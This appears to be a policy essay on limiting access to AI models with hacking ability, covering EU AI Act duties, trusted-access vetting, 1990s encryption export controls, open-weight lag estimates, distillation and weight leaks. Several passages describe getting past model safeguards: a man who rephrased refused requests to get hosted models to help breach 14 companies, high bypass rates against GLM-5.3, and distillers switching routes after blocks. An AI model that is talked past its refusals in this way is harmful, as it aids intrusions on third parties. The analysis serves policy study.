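The EU AI Act regulates use by dividing duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. People who use AI only for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers.

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Open-source models outside this group are exempt from some of the documentation duties.

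Further duties depend on how the AI is used. If Heron's hospital buys a diagnostic system that the law classes as high-risk, the system's provider must manage its risks and design it so that people can oversee it. The hospital must follow the instructions, put competent staff in charge, watch for problems and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the hospital itself turns the general model into a diagnostic tool, it may take on the provider's duties too.

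This division makes sense for Heron's three settings. Its developer can test for hacking ability before release, but only the hospital can make sure that a doctor reads the summaries. The division depends on regulators being able to identify and fine deployers, and part of it is not yet in force. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, to as late as August 2028 for products such as medical devices.

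### Attackers and defenders ask for the same things

A user's purpose is hard to verify. Filters may let through an attacker who words a request as a tester would, and they also block real defenders, as they did in the Hugging Face case.

Trusted access partly addresses this because the provider can look beyond the single request. It can ask whether the user is a real tester, whether the system's owner agreed to the test, and whether the account's activity over several weeks fits its stated purpose. For example, a bank's security team should mostly test the bank's own systems. If its account starts probing forty unrelated companies, the provider has reason to investigate, even if each request looks normal.

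But much of this depends on applicants telling the truth. For example, a company that applies for Anthropic's Red Team tier for its own testers has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. AI providers could also require proof that the applicant controls a system before letting a model attack it. Companies that issue security certificates for websites already make applicants show that they control the site.

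Vetting will also stop criminals more reliably than it stops states. Anthropic lets a small testing firm qualify for the Red Team tier with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and recent evidence of client work. These requirements are fair for a small firm, but a patient intelligence service could set up a firm that meets them. Identity checks therefore can't fully replace restrictions on some countries. But they do give investigators a name and a record of activity to start from, which an anonymous download does not.

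### Vetting favours large organisations

A volunteer who maintains a program that a large bank relies on may lack the bank's certificates, managed devices and staff to fill in the forms. Commey warns that controlled access can exclude people through price or eligibility, and the current rules do both. Anthropic offers no such access to users of its free plan. OpenAI lets individuals join Daybreak Blue, but looser refusals on its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, are available only through Red, which individuals normally can't join. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that open models are the fastest way to reach defenders beyond "just the biggest companies".

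Developers have made some allowances. Volunteers who maintain open-source software can apply for Anthropic's lowest tier. OpenAI is offering Daybreak to local governments, community banks and nonprofits, and plans to extend the offer to partner countries. Smaller organisations can also get help from an approved company. OpenAI lets its partners build the cyber models into their security products, and Anthropic approves firms that use Claude for customers and give them only the finished work. A clinic could benefit without being vetted, but it would have to pay the firm and trust it with confidential information.

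These measures weaken the objection most for ordinary defensive work, and much less for independent researchers who need to write attack code to prove that a flaw is real. Developers could judge these researchers by their record of responsibly reporting flaws, which is better evidence than the size of their employer.

Cisco has tried another approach with Antares, a family of small open-weight models for verified defenders, who can run them during an attack without asking a provider's permission. Aspen Digital, a policy group, wants the US government to help organisations get models instead of concentrating on restrictions. It also warns that many defenders can't judge whether a flaw reported by a model is real. A clinic with no security staff would gain little from approval to use a model unless someone also helped it check the results and fix the flaws.

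## The case that leaks make such differences pointless

Any rule that varies by country, date or user assumes that a developer can keep a model's abilities from somebody for long enough to matter. Some security specialists think this is no longer true of hacking, and would put the effort into defence instead. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The capability will reach the people the limit excludes.
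2. It will reach them before the limit achieves anything useful.
3. The limit has costs.
4. So developers and governments should drop the limit.

Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. Few people dispute that abilities eventually spread beyond one company, or that limits have downsides. But a limit that achieves something before it fails may be worth having despite those downsides, so leaks alone don't prove that limits are pointless.

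### "An unwinnable battle"

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), published in a cybersecurity newsletter while the US export controls on Anthropic's models were still in force, called trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It argued that governments should instead prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their desk, mainly by tightening security in their own systems and in private companies. Earlier that week, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had told organisations to prepare for faster attacks.

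Some of Uren's evidence comes from Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi 2.5. Independent testers found it competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released only about two months earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released only about six weeks earlier. But Kimi was worse at finding and exploiting flaws, the skills that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos. The comparison therefore supports the first premise better for routine hacking than for those skills.

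Uren also describes a young man in Addis Ababa who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He gave the models vague instructions and told them he had permission to test the systems. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he reworded the request and carried on. Uren thinks the man could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, on his own computer.

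That may be right, but the man was using hosted models, so he didn't need a leak. His success mostly shows how easily people get round refusals that depend on the wording of a request. It is much weaker evidence against checks on the user. He was careless enough to edit his CV on a server he was attacking from, and he would have struggled to produce the accreditation or client references that a trusted-access programme asks for.

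The argument is strongest as a claim about priorities. A government with money for only one programme might do more good by paying for repairs to software flaws than by checking the nationality of people who use AI models. A repaired flaw protects a hospital whoever the attacker is and whichever model they use, and repairs are badly behind. According to Aspen Digital, by 22 May Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had fixed 75 flaws. Several maintainers asked the company to slow down.

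Governments can usually do both, however, since the lawyers who work on export licences aren't the people who write software fixes. A shortage of people to make repairs is also a reason to want more time. Uren calls the defensive work "a heavy lift", so it is odd to treat even a short delay as worthless.

### What a leaky limit can still do

A limit on access that leaks may still delay attackers, raise their costs, reduce their number or leave them with a worse model. Suppose 1,000 criminals want to use Heron, a model whose developer admits only vetted users. After three months, 100 of them have got in through borrowed accounts, 300 have settled for a weaker open-weight model, and 600 have stuck to their old methods. Although the limit has leaked badly, it has kept 900 criminals from using Heron for three months.

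Uren accepts this kind of reasoning about police operations. The same newsletter discusses Operation Endgame, an international effort to shut down services that criminals use to spread malware. Police disrupted one such service, Bumblebee, in May 2024, but it was back by October, and another returned within three months. Uren compares the work to mowing a lawn, and still thinks it is worthwhile because criminals lose time rebuilding their tools and become warier of one another.

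Someone could defend limits on models in the same way, as work that developers repeat with each release. The main difference is that barring a country from Heron hurts many more honest people than closing a criminal service does. A leaky limit on a model therefore has to achieve more than a leaky police operation to be worth having.

Even a general head start may have some value. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* considers the danger of AI systems taking over and estimates that closed models are about six months ahead of open ones. If the closed models were safe and the open ones weren't, people could use those months to prepare. But the lead would be worth little if they didn't use it, and Raschka's estimate of the lead in December was about half as long.

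The first premise also depends on developers continuing to publish strong models, as they have so far. In defending open models, R Street Institute's *Model Panic* notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. The timing made the order look pointless, but Aspen Digital reports that XBOW, a company that tests security with AI, thought GLM-5.2 fell short of being the next Mythos.

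Governments could reduce this supply. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that Washington seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on a trade blacklist, and that Beijing was considering export restrictions that would cover open-weight models. If China stopped its companies from publishing their best models, new abilities would probably spread more slowly. But Moonshot still published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and restrictions on future models would not remove the copies people already have.

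### When only honest people obey

Some limits could be worse than no limits. An attacker who can't use Heron may switch to an open-weight model that refuses very little, while a hospital that obeys the rules goes without Heron. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* says that state-backed hackers banned by providers switched to models on their own computers. Cisco sells security products to defenders, so it has an interest in this argument, but one would expect a well-funded attacker to switch.

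The security professionals who signed June's open letter made a similar complaint about the export order. They said it had taken some of the best tools away from people who look for and fix flaws, according to Emerging Pictures' *Cybersecurity Experts Warn US Ban on Anthropic’s Most Advanced AI Models*.

A limit does more harm than good in this way only if defenders depend on the restricted model more than attackers do, which isn't always the case. If GLM-5.2 is good enough for an attacker, it may be good enough for many defenders too, as it was for Hugging Face's investigators. The limit would then make little difference to either side.

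But defenders often depend more than attackers on official access. A spy agency can run a very large model on its own machines, while a small hospital can't, and its managers may not allow Chinese software. A defender also gets more from a slightly better model, because it has to find every serious flaw in a system, while an attacker may need only one. The objection is therefore strong against a blanket ban such as the June order. If small hospitals can get in, it is weaker against trusted access, which gives defenders the restricted model first.

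### What would make a limit futile

What the futility argument has to prove depends on what the limit restricts.

| What the limit restricts | What must be true for the limit to be futile |
|---|---|
| Published weights | The excluded people can get a copy from someone else and have the computing power to run it |
| Hosted access | They can cheaply get as much use as they need, of this model or a comparable one, before the provider stops them |
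| A capability, whoever supplies it | Developers whom the limit does not bind have the ability, or soon will, and will let the excluded people use it |

Leaks nearly always make national limits on published weights pointless, because anyone can pass on a copy. Showing that it is also futile to withhold the weights from everyone requires a separate argument about theft or other developers.

The effect of leaks is harder to judge for hosted access. A criminal may need a borrowed account for only one evening to write an attack program, but a foreign laboratory that wants to send millions of questions has to stay unnoticed for much longer. The same limit could therefore fail to stop the criminal but still hinder the laboratory.

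The most ambitious claim is that limits on a capability are futile, because it depends on predicting what other companies will do. Theft of the weights, distillation and independent research could each make the claim true, but they take different lengths of time. The claim also has to be about a particular capability. If a limit is meant to stop people from finding new flaws in power grids, an open-weight model that is good enough for routine break-ins does not make it futile.

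### Encryption export controls in the 1990s

The United States has restricted exports of widely useful software before. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages, so companies needed a government licence to export most products with strong encryption. Mass-market software was much easier to export if its keys were only 40 bits long.

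A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used one $83,000 computer to try more than 830,000 keys a second. Trying them all at that speed would take about 15 days, and the student found the right key in eight days. Netscape offered 128-bit keys in a version of its popular web browser for North America. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so the same computer would have needed 2^88 times as long to try them all.

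*Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council report by an expert committee, studied the policy and found that officials wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption but did not expect to stop it. They also wanted to use the licensing process to learn about new products and influence them.

By that standard the controls had some success. The committee concluded that they had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the spread of encryption worldwide. People could already download strong encryption from the internet, but most wanted it inside the programs they used every day. American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales, and few foreign companies sold comparable programs with encryption built in. The committee could not separate this effect from a lack of interest, since few Americans used encryption either.

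The controls failed against the most important targets. Major powers used encryption they had developed themselves, some of it practically unbreakable. The committee also pointed out that the hostile states that most interested American spies were the least likely to have qualms about pirating American software.

Foreign encryption products then multiplied. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 from 35 countries, up from 656 eighteen months earlier. At least 167 used strong encryption. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the study. A count of products is also weak evidence of how many people used them. The 1996 committee had found some poor ones, including a British product that accepted a one-character key, but by 1999 Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign products about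 as good as American ones on average.

American law already partly addressed the futility argument. For most civilian goods with military uses, officials had to consider whether foreigners could buy an equivalent elsewhere. The government exempted commercial encryption from this requirement when President Clinton moved it to the Commerce Department in 1996. An order from the White House (1996) let officials consider foreign products but did not require them to lift controls because those products existed.

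### A book could leave, a disk could not

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to export it, and at first said the same of the academic paper describing it. He sued in 1995. Under the Commerce Department's later rules, people could generally export a program like Snuffle in a printed book without a licence, but needed one to send the same text abroad on a floppy disk or put it online.

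In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three appeal judges found these rules unconstitutional. They reasoned that programmers write source code for other people to read, and that officials had almost unlimited power over who could publish it. But the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government changed the rules before the rehearing, and Bernstein lost in 2003 because the judge found he had no standing to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The case left no binding appeal ruling for AI developers to rely on. Its reasoning would also apply less well to model weights than to source code, because nobody can read billions of numbers and understand the idea behind them.

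In January 2000 the Commerce Department gave up most of the policy. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies export encryption of any strength to individuals, businesses and other private users abroad. Foreign employees of American computer companies no longer needed a licence to work on encryption inside the United States, according to USIA (2000), a government information service. The government still required technical review before sale, reports afterwards, and licences that let officials examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armies and "nations of concern", according to the Bureau's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001).

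Both sides of the futility debate can use this history. The controls did delay the use of encryption, so they were not pointless from the start. But they became less useful each year as foreign products improved, and the government kept them for too long. The 1996 committee agreed with the futility argument that widespread encryption was inevitable in the long run, and thought it was good on balance. It did not conclude that the controls were pointless, however, and advised relaxing them gradually.

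### The weakness that came home

The controls made many Americans less secure, even though they did not apply inside the United States. Netscape let anyone download its browser, so it gave the download version weak encryption. Americans could buy a boxed version with stronger encryption, but far more of them used the free download because it was convenient. Microsoft shipped a version of Windows with 40-bit encryption as the default everywhere, and the committee expected that many American users would never replace that default.

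American companies lost business too. German banks could not get strong encryption in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers, so a German company called Brokat supplied it. Within about four years, Brokat went from almost nothing to holding half of the European market for internet banking software, according to a presidential advisory group that Hoffman and colleagues quote.

Some of the damage appeared 15 years after the policy ended. Early versions of the standard that protects web traffic included deliberately weak settings so that companies could export products that used the standard. After 2000 nobody needed these settings, but many programs still contained the code for them. In 2015 researchers used that code in an attack they named FREAK. *A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017) explains the attack in detail.

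The attacker has to be positioned between a user and a website, for example by controlling a café's wireless network. When the user's browser requests ordinary encryption, the attacker changes the request to one for the export version. The site replies with a weak 512-bit key, and a programming error makes the browser accept it, even though the browser never requested an export key. The attacker breaks the key by splitting a large number into its two prime factors, and can then read and alter the traffic.

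Breaking a key took hours, but many sites reused the same one for days, so an attacker could do the work in advance. More than a quarter of secure websites still supported the weak setting, and most mobile browsers had the error. According to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015), researchers spent about $100 to break a key from the website of the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications. With the key, they could insert content into the site but not enter the agency's network.

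The old export rules were only part of the cause, since FREAK also depended on the programming error and 15 years of neglect. But a second attack, Logjam, soon exploited another leftover export setting without relying on the same kind of error. A rule that makes companies spread a weakened product can cause harm long after the reason for the rule has gone.

### How far the comparison reaches

AI models resemble encryption software in several ways. Both are files that anyone can copy perfectly, and the most powerful states can build their own. Most people use whatever comes with a familiar product, so limits on that product affect them even when they could download something stronger for free. Limits aimed at foreigners can also hurt people at home, as the June order did.

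The effects on safety differ, though. Strong encryption mostly protects the person who uses it, and its spread mainly troubled spies and the police. Heron can protect its user's systems or break into someone else's. So although the world managed well with strong encryption everywhere, that is only weak evidence that it would manage well with Heron everywhere.

Models are also much harder to reproduce and run. Bernstein could print his program in a paper, and an ordinary computer could run it. At a thousand numbers to a page, the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 would fill 2.8 billion pages, and few people have the hardware to run them. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* says that someone needs the weights, the software that lets the model use tools, and the computing power for a model like Mythos. A leak of the weights doesn't supply the software or the computing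 power.

This slows the spread of abilities less than it might seem. A company can host an open-weight model and sell access to people who couldn't run it themselves. Good tools can also make up for a weaker model. According to Aspen Digital, the security researcher Niels Provos reproduced some of Mythos's findings with older, publicly available Anthropic models.

Hosting lets developers take back a model after release. Encryption companies could not do this once a foreign bank had a copy of a strong program. Anthropic can withdraw a hosted model within hours or repair it for every user at once, so a weak version on its servers would be much less likely to survive for 15 years the way the export settings did. If a developer published a deliberately weakened model and hospitals built their systems on it, the hospitals could well be stuck with the weak version for a similar time.

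Models also go out of date much faster than encryption software. A well-made encryption program from 1999 with a 128-bit key can still keep a message secret today. If an attacker gets Heron a year late, other models will have caught up and defenders will have fixed many of the flaws it can find. A three-month delay would have made almost no difference for encryption, but it could cover much of the period when Heron is unusually dangerous.

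## How soon a withheld capability appears elsewhere

A three-month delay may be worth having if nobody else will have a comparable model for six months, but not if a rival will publish one in three weeks. Researchers estimate how soon others will catch up by measuring the lag between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs comparably. Recent estimates range from two to ten months, partly because researchers test different abilities and count the months differently.

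### Hacking ability in mid-2026

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, compares two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. AISI first gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as attacking a website or working out how a program behaves without its source code. A data analyst with little security training could typically do the 18 easiest tasks, while the eight hardest usually take a specialist with more than ten years' experience.

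GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from February, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The institute also had the models attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten tries of up to 100 million tokens each (tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write). GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, ending about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not one of the best closed models at hacking.

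AISI estimated from these results that the lag is 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, which trailed by more than seven months on the network. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't keep a long plan going. The networks are also easier to attack than well-defended real ones, since the attacker starts inside, nobody is defending, and setting off an alarm has no consequences.

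The open-weight models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with 28 cents for V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro more than 40 times for the price of running Opus 4.5 once, which may partly make up for V4-Pro being weaker. The institute used other companies to host the open-weight models, so real costs may differ.

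AISI warned against using these lags to predict future ones. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. GLM-5.2 had only caught up with models from before those jumps, so its results could not show whether later open-weight models would make similar ones. The results also don't support conclusions about abilities other than hacking.

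### Have open-weight models caught up with Mythos?

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the first serious test. AISI and its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined it together in July, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, while the two best models did so in six and seven.

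The two institutes also asked models to write attack code for 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' programs. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent, but the test gives credit for partial progress, such as making the browser crash. K3 never carried out the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target, whereas the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The assessment does not give a lag in months. An average score would be a poor guide to the lag here, because a developer that withholds a model over the most serious attacks needs to know when other models will be able to carry out those attacks.

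GLM-5.3 came closer. Z.ai published its weights on 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it could build complete attacks without human help. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 can do this too, and that simple techniques got round its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Fasano, Fleischer and their colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the best open-weight model at hacking.

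GLM-5.3 was probably still weaker than Mythos Preview. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was Irregular's best result for an open model, but it was behind the leading closed ones. Barry puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release, if that is what Barry means, those models date from late January or February, before Mythos Preview was publicly known. Whether the capability spread within five months depends on whether another model has to match Mythos Preview or only has to be able to carry out such attacks at all.

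### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of general ability mostly give shorter lags. The research group Epoch AI combined many tests into one index and found that the best open-weight models were four months behind on average between January and May 2026. Raschka used an index from Artificial Analysis and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released in November.

Other researchers found longer lags. Lyptus Research estimated a lag of 5.7 months from 291 hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. *How far behind are open models?* compared models across 17 tests and found that the lag depended heavily on whether the developers could have seen the test questions.

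| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 64 days at release; 93 days by 3 December |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various | 4 to 6 months on public tests; 8 to 10 on private ones |

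Even for a single model, the lag depends on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses another Artificial Analysis index and puts GLM-5.2 at 3.4 months behind. The same model was four months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks and nearly seven months behind on the simulated network. Kimi K3.1 Pro's short lag in general ability may also be a poor guide to its lag in hacking, since Moonshot removed cyberattack material from its training.

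Researchers also disagree about what counts as catching up. Epoch AI recalculates its index many times from random samples of the test results, and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5 per cent of those calculations. This standard is generous because an open-weight model can meet it even if its best estimate is lower than the closed model's. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

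Public tests probably overstate what open-weight models can do, because developers can tune their models to the published questions. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight developers do this more aggressively than others. Private tests are therefore better for predicting real attacks, although they are hard for outsiders to check.

The lag for a withheld model also depends on the starting date. Raschka counts from the day a closed model becomes publicly available, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Suppose Heron's developer finishes the model on 1 December, gives it to forty organisations on 1 March and opens it to the public on 1 April. If an equally capable open-weight model comes out on 1 August, the public lag is four months, but the forty organisations have had the capability for five months and the developer for eight.

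The lag also grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although the model itself was the same. People who didn't need the weights could use it sooner, because Moonshot had offered it on its own servers since 23 October, 52 days after the release of the closed model it matched.

### Is the lag shrinking?

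AISI's figures suggest that the lag in hacking shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, but the other measurements don't show a steady trend. Epoch AI earlier found that the lag in general ability averaged 3.5 months from January 2023 to October 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Its later figure of four months is well inside that range, and Epoch AI calculated the two averages differently. For about seven weeks in 2024 its index showed no lag, because Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model.

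How the lag has changed over time also depends on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that it peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, while *How far behind are open models?* finds that it was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Raschka finds lags at release of 71 days for Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. There are so few leading open-weight models that one strong release can look like a trend.

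The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Lyptus Research measured hacking tasks by how long they would take a human expert, and found that the length of task models could manage had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open-weight models were also 5.7 months behind the best closed models, so they could manage tasks about half as long. If the doubling time fell to three months and the lag stayed the same, they could manage tasks only about a quarter as long.

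### Rivals that get there on their own

A withheld ability may appear first at another closed developer. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AISI counts both models among the largest jumps it has seen, though they may not be equally good at hacking. OpenAI could not have copied Mythos Preview in 16 days, so the two companies must have been working towards similar abilities at the same time.

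If only Anthropic had limited access, its head start might have been little more than two weeks. But OpenAI could still filter requests to GPT-5.5 and ban people who misused it. So the four to seven months until a comparable open-weight model arrives is a better estimate of how long developers acting together could keep an ability under some control.

Later developers can often reach the same level with less computing. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 5.8 × 10^24 operations. Its much less certain estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is about eleven times as high. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-5 scored 150. Moonshot may have used better training methods, learned from published research or trained on the outputs of other companies' models. Governments and companies disagree sharply about how much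 training on those outputs explains the result.

### How much does distillation explain?

A developer that distils a stronger model sends it many questions, discards the bad answers and trains its own model on the rest. This can be cheaper than working out how to produce such answers independently, especially if the stronger model's answers include its step-by-step reasoning. The new model may learn some of the original's abilities well and others badly.

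In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies said in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that the companies had collected billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, and said it had significantly shortened their development times and lowered their costs.

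The agencies also described the methods. Teams of developers shared premium subscriptions and bought access through middlemen. If a provider blocked one route, their software automatically switched to another. The teams also checked the quality of the answers, in case the provider had deliberately made them worse.

Moonshot disputes this account of its success. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) reports in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that the company attributes Kimi K3's gains mainly to its own changes to the model's architecture, not to copying existing models. After American developers strengthened their defences against distillation, Chinese developers released no flagship model for about two months, which some people took as proof that they depended on distillation. 佘 adds that Moonshot then improved its model again with K3.1 Pro.

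K3.1 Pro is a reasonable counterexample to the claim that Chinese developers can only copy, but it is weaker evidence that distillation matters little. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, so it would have kept anything K3 had learned from American models. Moonshot could also have got round the new defences or reused answers it had collected before them.

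Moonshot's architectural changes don't settle the matter either, because a developer can design its own architecture and still train the model on someone else's answers. But the agencies' figures mostly show how much the companies collected, not how much it helped. Billions of tokens are a small fraction of the trillions that developers use to train a leading model, though a small set of excellent answers can matter a lot late in training. The best evidence would come from comparing two otherwise identical models, one trained with the American answers and one without. Only the developers could easily do this, and they have little reason to publish an unflattering result.

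How long a limit is likely to last depends partly on whether other developers rely mainly on distillation or on independent research to match the withheld capability. Keeping a model off public servers, or catching customers who collect answers in bulk, can lengthen a developer's lead if others rely mainly on distillation, but will change the date only slightly if they rely mainly on their own research. Distillation can't start until the distiller can query the model, so a developer that gives Heron only to forty vetted organisations also makes it harder to copy.

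### LLaMA and the leaks since

A withheld capability spreads fastest when the weights leak, because nobody has to train a new model. On 24 February 2023 Meta announced the language model LLaMA and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. People shared them through BitTorrent, where people who download a file also pass it on, so there was no central copy for Meta to delete. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files kept circulating. By 10 March a programmer had published software that could run the smallest version on a laptop.

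There has been at least one confirmed leak since. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu. Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral model. LLaMA was probably also leaked by someone with a legitimate copy, so neither leak seems to have required breaking into the developer's servers.

The risk of a leak therefore grows with the number of organisations that hold a copy of the weights. If Heron's developer gave the weights to forty organisations, and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of leaking them within a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 33 per cent (1 − 0.99^40), and a single leak would end the limit for everyone. Giving the same organisations hosted access instead avoids this risk, although the developer's own servers remain a target.

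Theft from a leading closed developer is much harder to predict. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed case, so there are no past thefts from which to estimate how often it happens or how long it takes. A thief would need time to copy a large model. At one byte per number, a model the size of Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes. Copying it takes about six hours at one gigabit per second, but 26 days at ten megabits per second. A developer that strictly limits traffic leaving its servers therefore has more time to notice a theft, unless an employee can carry the model out on a disk.

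### When a download becomes usable

Once the weights are public, some people can use them much sooner than others. If each of the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 cost $3 an hour to rent, running the model would cost about $4,600 a day. An intelligence service could afford this indefinitely. A criminal gang might pay for a few days before a large theft, if a cloud company accepted it as a customer. A student or a small clinic probably couldn't afford it.

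That recommendation suits a company with many users better than it suits one patient attacker. Compressed to half a byte per number, K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes. They might fit on a dozen chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, which is still far more than a home computer has, though the model would run more slowly and might lose some accuracy.

Most people will instead pay a company that hosts the model, and the cost will depend on how much they use it. AISI's attempts on the simulated network, for example, cost $46 each. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises another experiment, in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 per attack, before users had received the fixes. That price would deter few serious criminals. But a hosting company can monitor its customers and refuse requests, so an attacker who wants to avoid this still needs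 hardware.

Models that run on ordinary computers take longer to catch up. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched the best models from up to a year earlier. A government laboratory could download a model as capable as Heron in late summer, but by that measure a hobbyist might have to wait until the following spring for one that runs on an ordinary computer.

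Giving a weaker model more tokens for each task can partly make up for its weakness. According to The Decoder, when Lyptus Research raised GPT-5.3 Codex's limit from two million tokens to ten million, the length of hacking task it could manage rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At the rate of progress Lyptus measured, better models would take about ten months to bring the same gain. Open-weight models may not benefit as much. GLM-5.2 had 100 million tokens for each attempt on AISI's network and still stalled at step 11 on average.

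A weaker model can be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that refuses to help. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind leading closed models on hacking and biology tasks but refused none of the tasks involving offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. For a criminal who can't get past those refusals, GLM-5.2 may be the first model to offer such help, even though it is months behind in capability.

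## Whether national limits on access can be enforced

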